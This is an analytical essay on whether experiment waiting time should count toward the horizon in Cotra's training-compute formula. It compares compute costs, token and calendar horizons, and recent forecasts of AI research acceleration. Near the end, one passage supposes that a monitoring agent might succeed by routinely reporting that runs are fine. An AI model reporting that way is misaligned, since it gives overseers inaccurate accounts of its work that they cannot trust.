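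Du and colleagues report the two kinds of training separately. Their model started at 37.9%. Imitating records of general coding work raised it to 47.0%, imitating records of machine-learning and scientific experiments raised it to 62.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.7%. About 70% of the total gain therefore came before the agent had to wait for any experiments of its own. But other, mostly larger models had produced the machine-learning records. Imitating such records is a good way for a small model to catch up, but these results are much weaker evidence that records could improve the best available model.

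A developer could also train a model to predict the results of experiments and use its predictions as rewards. The classifier agent would then get a score in seconds instead of two days. Suppose the predictor compares two edits and picks the better one with probability a. If its errors are random, they multiply the learning signal by 2a − 1, and the agent needs about 1/(2a − 1)² times as many comparisons as it would with a perfect predictor. That is 4 times as many at 75% accuracy, 25 times at 60% and 100 times at 55%. A poor predictor would save calendar time but greatly increase the computation needed to train the agent.

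Systematic errors are worse, because extra comparisons don't average them out. If the predictor overrates complicated ideas, the agent will learn to propose them. Earlier studies by Si and colleagues give some reason to worry about this, because research ideas from language models often looked convincing to expert reviewers but proved ineffective when people carried them out. It might be safer to let the predictor choose which ideas to test and train the agent only on the real scores. The agent would still have to wait for those experiments, but it would waste fewer on ideas unlikely to work.

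## The computation used by the experiments themselves

A failed experiment wastes computation as well as time. While the classifier agent sits idle for two days, at least one other processor is training the classifier. One modern AI chip, or accelerator, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 200,000 seconds. An agent with 100 billion parameters needs only about 10¹⁵ FLOP to process its 6,000 tokens. The developer pays for both, but Cotra's formula includes only the agent's computation.

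A chip that runs for twice as long does twice as much arithmetic, so experiments that take longer often use more computation. Waiting time is therefore a rough proxy for this computation, which the formula omits.

### Why the formula has no term for the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions. For a game-playing agent it is the game engine, and for the classifier agent it includes the training run. Cotra considered the computation needed to run the environment but added no term for it, because she expected the model to account for most of the total.

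For a model that works only with text, code, images, audio or video, she thought the environment would use almost no computation compared with the model. She also thought that some mathematical worlds that take little computation to run might be rich enough to train a very capable agent. She was less certain about games, because she understood that a game engine used about as much computation as the agent playing the game. But the agents still played far from perfectly, so developers could train larger ones in the same games, and the engine's share would shrink. If training required several intelligent agents to interact, copies of one model could play all the parts. She was less sure about simulated worlds with complex physics, though she still thought the model would probably use most of the computation.

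A critic on the EA Forum objected to this for her most extreme estimate, which assumes that training might take as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons evolved, or about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The critic pointed out that what a brain does depends on what the animal sees and feels, so anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate the surroundings too. It was unclear how much computation this would add. Running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, while simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might be too much for any supercomputer.

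One reply tried to estimate how much computation such a world would need. Cotra estimates that the brains together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, so using another 4 × 10²⁴ for their surroundings would raise the total by only 40%. That would provide nearly 10¹² FLOP per second for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, about as much as a high-end graphics card provides. The critic doubted that the world would divide so neatly, because things move from one square to the next. Another participant warned that simulations might not get cheaper as fast as machine learning does.

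Nobody settled how detailed the environment would have to be, but someone the critic consulted suggested a useful standard. An environment that adds 10% to the computation is within the forecast's margin of error, but one that uses ten times as much computation as the model makes the estimate wrong.

### Why AI research is a harder case

Cotra's argument about games works because the game stays the same while the agent improves. A stronger chess player doesn't need a larger board. A stronger AI researcher may well need larger experiments, because a change that helps a small network can do nothing for a big one. METR (2026) notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they can accurately measure how a new pretraining method performs on a frontier model. (Pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text.)

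Suppose the experiment trains a network with as many parameters as the agent. Computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters in both cases, so the size cancels when we compare them. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one. If the agent processes 50,000 tokens and the experiment trains on a billion, which is a short run by current standards, the experiment uses about 60,000 times as much computation as the agent. Making the agent larger doesn't reduce this ratio if the experimental network grows with it. With these token counts, the network would have to be about 60,000 times smaller than the agent for the two to use the same amount of computation.

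Random variation also increases the computation that experiments use. METR had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Training times and results vary from run to run, so METR told the agents to confirm promising ideas with eight runs each. Eight runs use eight times as much computation as one, but with enough machines to do them in parallel, they take no longer, and the agent has only a few more numbers to read.

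### Adding experiments to the formula

The extended formula is

Training FLOP = N × (M + E)

N is the number of episodes, M is the FLOP the model performs per episode, and E is the FLOP its experiments perform per episode. E equals the number of chips, times the FLOP each performs per second, times the running time. For an agent that only reads and writes text, E is close to zero, so the original formula is fine.

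Suppose an agent processes 50,000 tokens in each episode and launches one 24-hour run on a single accelerator. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That speed is slightly optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 chip and assumes that most training achieves 15% to 35% of it. At those rates, the run performs between 1.3 × 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

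An agent with 10¹¹ active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) performs about two FLOP per parameter per token, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for the whole 50,000-token episode. The experiment uses about 3,500 times as much. But at 5 tokens per subjective second, the episode lasts 10,000 subjective seconds, and a model of the size Cotra assumed would use 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly three times as much as the experiment.

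These figures cover only running the agent. Training it also requires a backward pass through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If the algorithm first runs another forward pass over the finished text, each episode takes about four times as much computation as running the agent alone. The experiment's figure needs no such correction because it already includes all the chip's computation.

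| | Agent with 10¹¹ active parameters | Agent of Cotra's central size |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per subjective second | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |
| Running the agent for one episode | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Running and updating the agent | 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Experiment | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Experiment ÷ running the agent | about 3,500 | about 0.35 |
| Experiment ÷ running and updating the agent | about 860 | about 0.09 |

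Cotra's figure in the right-hand column is low because it pairs a very large agent with a very small experiment. By the common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, one accelerator can train a network with about 540 million parameters in a day. Cotra's central model has more than 500,000 times as many parameters. Such an agent might learn a lot from small experiments, but if it needed 1,000 accelerators for a day, the experiment would use about 350 times as much computation as running the agent.

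The left-hand column is closer to current agents, but most of their training is text prediction, which involves no experiments. Pretraining a model with 10¹¹ active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Luo and colleagues' 200 steps of 64 episodes come to 12,800 episodes. If each included a one-day experiment on one chip, the experiments would use 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 7% as much as pretraining. With a million episodes, they would use almost six times as much as pretraining. Shrinking the datasets or predicting the results, as described earlier, would reduce both this computation and the wait.

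### When waiting time is a poor proxy

Adding a wait to H counts the computation the agent would have used if it had been running the whole time. For a model of Cotra's central size, each second of waiting adds 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is what 25 chips perform in a second. Counting the wait is therefore about right for an experiment that uses 25 chips, but it overstates the computation of a one-chip experiment by a factor of 25 and understates that of a 10,000-chip experiment by a factor of 400. For the agent with 10¹¹ active parameters, each second adds only 10¹² FLOP, so counting the wait understates the computation of even a one-chip experiment by a factor of 400.

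The number of chips is only part of the problem, since some waits involve hardly any computation at all. Each of these takes about 24 hours:

| What happens during the wait | Experiment computation |
|---|---|
| A person takes a day to review the result | none |
| A large dataset copies over a slow connection | almost none |
| The job sits in a queue and then runs on one chip for ten minutes | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
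| The job runs all day on one chip | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| The job runs all day on 10,000 chips | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP |

Developers can also shorten the wait by using more chips. In earlier versions of METR's speedrun test, each agent had one machine with eight H100 chips. METR later gave each agent four such machines and let it run experiments in parallel. The agents waited less between experiments and spent money on their own processing about twice as fast. METR describes this as an anecdotal observation.

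Running time indicates how much money was spent better than it indicates how many FLOP were used, because a developer pays for a reserved chip even when it is idle. Denain and Wu explain that research uses chips less efficiently than large training runs do, losing time to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs.

### What experiments cost in practice

Each of METR's speedrun tests cost up to $10,000 over five days. In most of them, experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost, or roughly two to nine times the cost of the agent's own processing. That ratio is far below the 3,500 in the worked example, partly because the training runs were short. The program the agents started from takes about 86 seconds on eight chips. At the speed assumed above, that is 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than 1% of what one chip can do in a day.

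The gap is also smaller in dollars than in FLOP. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, a day on one chip costs $36 to $72. If a company charges $10 per million tokens, the agent's 50,000 tokens cost 50 cents. The experiment then costs about 100 times as much as the agent, although it uses 3,500 times as many FLOP. The agent costs more per FLOP because chips usually perform fewer FLOP per second when they generate text than when they train a model, and presumably because the price of a token includes some profit.

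METR thinks its agents ran too many experiments because they always had machines available. Human contributors to the same contest used far less computing power. METR interviewed two people who held 25 of the contest's records between them, and each had spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total. That is around $280 per record. They estimated that six of those records took an average of 24 hours of work each, worth $3,600 at METR's assumed wage. One of them said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

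Their thinking and experiments were much closer when measured in FLOP. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, 24 hours of thought takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At $2 an hour, $280 of chip time provides about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even with the contest's unusually small models, the experiments still make up about two-thirds of the total, so an estimate that left them out would be too low by a factor of about three.

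Experiments at AI companies are much larger, and companies seem to spend far more on them than on the final training runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu compared three companies:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
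| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar they spent on final runs, the companies spent between $3.40 and $9.40 on other research and development. Some of that money went to generating training data and training unreleased models rather than to experiments. The ratio in FLOP is probably smaller than the ratio in dollars, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

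The OpenAI figure is uncertain. Epoch AI based the $5 billion on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last months of 2024. It also had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest of the models, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $130 million to about $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the conclusion that final runs were a minority of the spending seems fairly safe.

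Most of the experiments served human researchers and had nothing to do with training an agent, so these figures aren't estimates of E. But they suggest that an agent learning to do the same work on real projects would need experiments that use a lot of computation. Cotra's formula also omits the experiments that developers need to design the final run, and covers only the run itself.

The cost of running research agents has grown quickly since then. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent processing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which cites OpenAI's November update. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the top figure at $23,000 a day.

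The agents probably still cost much less than OpenAI spends on experiments and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, and that research and development took roughly half of its compute in 2025. If the split stays the same, research and development will get about $68 million a day. To spend that much on agents, OpenAI would need about 28,000 researchers at the median rate, or 3,000 at the top rate. The comparison probably overstates the agents' cost, since OpenAI presumably pays less to run them than it charges customers.

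The balance could change soon. At the growth rate Edelman and Emberson (2026) find in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a tenfold gap would close in a little over three months. But more agents may also lead to more experiments. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. It expects compute to limit research more as other bottlenecks ease.

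Agents and experiments also compete for the same chips. In August, OpenAI required researchers to use more secure systems for its Astra model, and the number of chips assigned to training and experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models expanded enough to offset about 85% of the drop. An experiment that occupies a chip for a day therefore probably displaces other research, even if the agent waiting for it uses no computation.

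## Training-cost and date estimates under each reading

The table gives H for five AI research tasks, measured first in wall-clock time and then in tokens, at 5 tokens per subjective second. The token counts are illustrative because published evaluations tend to give time limits instead. For example, OpenAI allowed agents 24 hours for each MLE-bench competition, and METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes seven research tasks that agents attempted under several time limits.

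| Task | Tokens processed | H by the calendar (seconds) | H by tokens (subjective seconds) | Effect of counting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-minute training loop | 20,000 | 300 | 4,000 | 13 times higher |
| 24-hour training run | 50,000 | 86,400 | 10,000 | 9 times lower |
| 3-day post-training run (further training of an existing model) | 100,000 | 259,200 | 20,000 | 13 times lower |
| 90-day pretraining run | 200,000 | 7,776,000 | 40,000 | 194 times lower |
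| Two-hour derivation with no experiment | 5 million | 7,200 | 1,000,000 | 139 times higher |

Counting tokens lowers H for slow experiments and raises it for quick experiments and pure reasoning. It also changes the order of the tasks. By the calendar, the pretraining run has by far the longest horizon, about 1,000 times that of the derivation. By tokens, the derivation's horizon is 25 times longer than the pretraining run's. (Processing 5 million tokens in two hours takes about 700 tokens a second, so it would require a very fast model or several copies working at once.)

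The calendar horizons of the four tasks with experiments differ by up to a factor of 26,000 and span all three of Cotra's ranges, while their token horizons differ by up to a factor of ten and all fall in her medium range.

The calendar column gives such a low figure for the five-minute loop because it leaves out the agent's own work. The earlier examples added the agent's processing to the wait. That sum is 4,300 seconds for the loop, which is close to the token figure, but still more than 7.8 million seconds for the pretraining run. Adding the two therefore corrects the underestimate for quick work but not the overestimate for slow experiments.

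The results depend heavily on the token counts. The two columns match when the agent processes 5 tokens for every second of waiting, or 432,000 tokens for the 24-hour run, 1.3 million for the three-day run and 39 million for the 90-day run. Some current agents may exceed the first two figures. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent processing per day in October, which would buy 240 million tokens at $10 per million. If the agents did 100 tasks a day, each task would take 2.4 million tokens, and counting tokens would raise H for both the 24-hour and the three-day run. But much of that text may be the same context billed repeatedly, and rereading it from a cache takes little computation. Even with ten times as many tokens per task, counting tokens would still lower H for the 90-day run.

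### From horizons to FLOP

The 90-day run and the derivation show the largest effects in each direction. With the shorthand of H × 10³⁰ FLOP, the estimates are as follows:

| Task | By the calendar | By tokens, at 1 per subjective second | By tokens, at 5 | By tokens, at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day pretraining run | 8 × 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 4 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| Two-hour derivation | 7 × 10³³ | 5 × 10³⁶ | 10³⁶ | 5 × 10³⁵ |

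The choice of rate changes the token estimates by a factor of ten, but it doesn't change whether the token or calendar estimate is larger in any of the five rows. The 24-hour run comes closest to reversing. At 1 token per subjective second, its H is 50,000, a little over half the calendar figure. The five-minute loop's token estimate would fall below its calendar estimate only if the rate exceeded 67 tokens per subjective second, well above any human rate.

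The totals are rougher than the ratios between them. In the comments on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), a reader gives 22 trillion as the median number of data points in her report. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, that makes the multiplier about 2 × 10²⁹ instead of 10³⁰. This would reduce every figure in the table to about a fifth and leave the ratios unchanged.

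The pretraining row is artificial, because if each data point were a 90-day pretraining run, the developer would need 22 trillion runs. If each run occupied 1,000 chips, it would use about 7,800 times as much computation as the agent's own processing, and the total would be about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP, 40 times the calendar estimate. The token estimate of 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP is a reasonable total only if the agent can learn the skill mainly from sources that require less computation, such as records of old runs or much smaller experiments.

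### From FLOP to years

To convert a difference in training computation into years, we need to know how fast the affordable amount grows. If it grows by a factor of g each year, then

Years of difference = log(ratio of the two estimates) / log(g)

Cotra's 2020 assumptions about algorithms, chip prices and spending imply that effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year (1.3 doublings). Once spending reaches her cap, growth falls to about 1.7 times a year (0.8 doublings), although spending can still rise slowly with GDP. Recent growth has been much faster. Astral Codex Ten reports that the computation available to developers has grown 3.6 times a year and their efficiency in using it 3 times a year, so effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year.

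| Task | Effect of counting tokens | 2020 assumptions | 2020 assumptions, spending capped | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-minute training loop | later | 2.9 years | 4.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 24-hour training run | earlier | 2.4 years | 3.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 3-day post-training run | earlier | 2.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 90-day pretraining run | earlier | 5.8 years | 9.5 years | 2.2 years |
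| Two-hour derivation | later | 5.5 years | 8.9 years | 2.1 years |

These shifts assume that the task sets the horizon for all of training. They would be smaller if the task made up only part of training.

Most of the difference between the 2020 assumptions and recent growth comes from algorithms. Cotra expected them to improve by about 30% a year, and Astral Codex Ten puts the actual figure at 200%. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image classifier was an easy task.

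Astral Codex Ten concludes that the choice of horizon hardly matters, since the forecast spans about twelve orders of magnitude and growth is exponential. This is partly right. The median compute estimate for Cotra's long range is ten million times that for her short range, which is about 18 years of growth under her assumptions and seven years at the recent rate. Seven years is still a large difference when many forecasts put the date within the next five. The blog also notes that keeping only Cotra's anchor for a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. When horizons are counted in tokens, the four tasks with experiments fall at the low end of that range, between about 1 and 11 subjective hours.

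Recent growth may not last. If spending and chip prices stopped changing and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the difference for the pretraining run would grow from 2.2 to 4.8 years.

### Cotra's move towards short horizons

By 2022, Cotra had raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median to 2040. Two of the several reasons she gives in her *Two-year update* concern the horizon.

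She had previously imagined that a transformative model would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. She now thought automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough. If human developers would need ten years to build an AI scientist without AI help, AI developers that made them ten times as fast would reduce that to one year.

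This lower bar also made it less important for a model to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which had been her main reason for a long horizon. She still thought training for such meta-learning would be expensive, and had seen little evidence in two years that it was getting cheaper. But she thought the first AI systems to speed up AI research might not need it, because they could learn from the enormous amount of existing code. She noted that code contains much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out a lot of the thinking and experimentation that produced it.

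She therefore gave significant weight to simply scaling up language models to about the size of a brain. Text prediction has a horizon of about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 seconds in her original short-horizon range. She expected some reinforcement learning afterwards, but with many orders of magnitude less data.

Text prediction involves no waiting, so the calendar and token readings agree about that part of the training. They can still disagree about the reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spends 10³⁰ FLOP on text prediction and then trains the model on 90-day experiments, using a millionth as many data points. By tokens, the experiments phase adds 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 4%. By the calendar, it adds nearly 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP and costs almost eight times as much as the text prediction. (A millionth as many data points would still mean tens of millions of 90-day experiments,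 so in practice the developer would have to use shorter ones.)

Some of Cotra's changes had the opposite effect or were unrelated to the horizon. Newer scaling results indicated that data should grow in proportion to a model's parameters, so a model ten times as large needs ten times the data instead of about six times. She also found that her figure for computation per dollar in 2020 was nearly ten times too low. Under her growth assumptions, correcting it makes the estimated dates about two and a half years earlier, roughly the same change as measuring the horizon of a 24-hour experiment in tokens instead of wall-clock time.

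Readers questioned whether short-horizon models could speed up research as much as she expected. One accepted that automated search could find small improvements to network designs and training methods, but doubted that these would produce an explosive feedback loop. Such a loop might require a much more efficient learning algorithm, which is harder to find by trial and error. Another argued that computing power limits AI research more than labour does, since several recent records had come from combining simple, known methods with huge training runs. If so, agents could be cheap to train and still not speed up research much.

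### Forecasts based on human task length

More recent forecasts often skip the training formula. The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, originally used METR's time horizon, the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecaster chooses the task length an AI would need to handle for some milestone, estimates how fast the horizon is growing, and calculates when it will reach that length. The model converts the chosen length into the effective compute needed to reach it, so it can also account for changes in computing power and the speed of research.

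*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives dates for the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo reduced the task length required for this milestone, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, and shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The shorter requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate, so it probably explains less than half of the change.

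Waiting matters much less in this kind of forecast, but the result can depend on whether task times include it. If a year-long project includes six months of waiting for experiments, leaving out the wait halves the required task length. At a doubling time of four months, this moves the forecast milestone four months earlier. Cotra's formula gives hundredfold differences because an agent can stop processing for months, whereas a person on a long project usually finds other work during most waits.

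Deciding what task length the milestone requires is harder. The AI Futures Project came to see this as a serious weakness of the method, and by August 2026 it gave more weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo guessed that this speed-up was about twofold at the time and would reach 20-fold at the Automated Coder milestone. He assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take about 21 months.

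Benchmark horizons may also be far longer than the horizons agents achieve on real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's data with records of agents' work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that, at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. His reconstruction for the best model on September 1 gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal estimate is about 12 minutes. If the requirement applies to real work, a factor of 33 adds about five doublings, or 20 months at Kokotajlo's rate. Naam thinks the internal horizons are also growing more slowly, which would add to the delay.

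He considers several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, and that the composite benchmark index behind his conversion may be a poor measure. Any of these would shrink the gap. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

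### Experiment time as a limit on research

Once capable agents exist, the time and computation that experiments take can limit how fast research goes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the computation available for experiments, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. The exponent λ sets how much faster research goes with more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment computation is the bottleneck, so the equation has no term for human or artificial researchers, and adding a million agents would not change the result.

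In this model, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute. If developers' compute grows half as fast, METR's time horizon also grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, the researchers find that AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

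Part of the theory has been tested, but on only two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and with most of the time horizons measured indirectly, from other benchmarks. Within each family, the horizon rose roughly as a power of training computation, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The test covers only how training computation affects the horizon, so it doesn't show that experiments are the bottleneck in research.

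They also sketch a version with labour, which replaces E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the amount of research labour and α is its share. Suppose α is 0.5 and λ is 1. If agents multiply research labour by ten while experiment computation stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. To make progress 1.7 times as fast, agents would have to multiply labour by about 2.9.

Neither equation includes the time an experiment takes. Suppose a project has 20 three-day experiments, each of which depends on the previous result, and a person spends another 60 days thinking and writing code. The project takes 120 days. An agent that does the person's part 50 times as fast still needs about 61 days, so the project goes only about twice as fast. Agents with better judgement could finish sooner by choosing more informative experiments and running only ten. In August 2026, the AI Futures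 Project added a similar delay to its model to account for the time developers need to retrain models with new algorithms. This lowered the model's estimated probability of very rapid progress after automation.

This limit on research is separate from the cost of training the agent. The developer pays the training cost before the agent exists, while the limit applies afterwards to every project, even if the agent uses no tokens while waiting. A forecaster who includes the 90 days of a pretraining run in H and also assumes that research has to wait for such runs counts the same delay twice. If the forecaster instead uses tokens in the formula and experiment time in the model of research, the agent might arrive two years earlier but speed up research less than its skills would suggest.

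Recent evidence suggests that experiments haven't prevented a considerable speed-up so far. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from the summer had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

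They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noting that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. These forecasts depend on the current pace of research and don't require a value for H.

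The evidence for the speed-up is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A company can also speed up for a while by automating the coding and analysis between experiments, until the experiments themselves take up most of the remaining time. In the example above, the first doubling of the agent's speed saves 30 days, but going from 50 to 100 times human speed saves only about half a day.

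### Do long waits make tasks harder?

OpenAI has published figures that allow a rough test. From August 1 to October 18, 2026, its agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users (inference and serving code). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports both figures from OpenAI's November update.

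Agents find it easier to monitor a training run than to write serving code, even though a run can last for weeks and an agent can often test serving code within minutes. These results fit the token horizon better than wall-clock delay. An agent that monitors a run reads a short log now and then, while one that writes serving code may have to read a large codebase and debug its changes many times before it knows whether they work.

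But several other things could explain the gap, including how long the tasks take people. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If success keeps falling at that rate along an S-shaped curve like METR's, a drop from 79% to 25% would require tasks about 40 times as long. For example, monitoring tasks would have to take people ten minutes and serving tasks six and a half hours. That difference seems too large to explain the whole gap, although reading a log and reporting a problem could easily take ten minutes.

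Monitoring may also involve less waiting than one might expect. If a researcher asks an agent to check last night's run, the agent can answer at once because the run has already finished. If most runs have no serious problems, an agent could also do well by usually reporting that everything is fine, depending on how OpenAI judges success.

Ease of checking probably matters too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't require many new ideas. The horizon at 90% reliability would be much shorter, perhaps hours or days. An agent working on serving code can get quick feedback by measuring speed and running tests, but this feedback may be unreliable because some faults may appear only under heavy traffic or on hardware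 that the agent can't use for testing.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. They might hand over nearly all routine monitoring but ask for help with serving code only when they are stuck. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected its comparison between March and October. Differences in delegation could also distort the comparison between types of task.

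Even a clean comparison would provide little evidence about the cost of training, because the success rates are for agents that have already been trained. The figures are still evidence against the simpler idea that a long wait for the result makes a task hard for an agent. A better test would give agents the same bug to fix in two versions of a training program, one that shows the result after ten minutes and another after two days.
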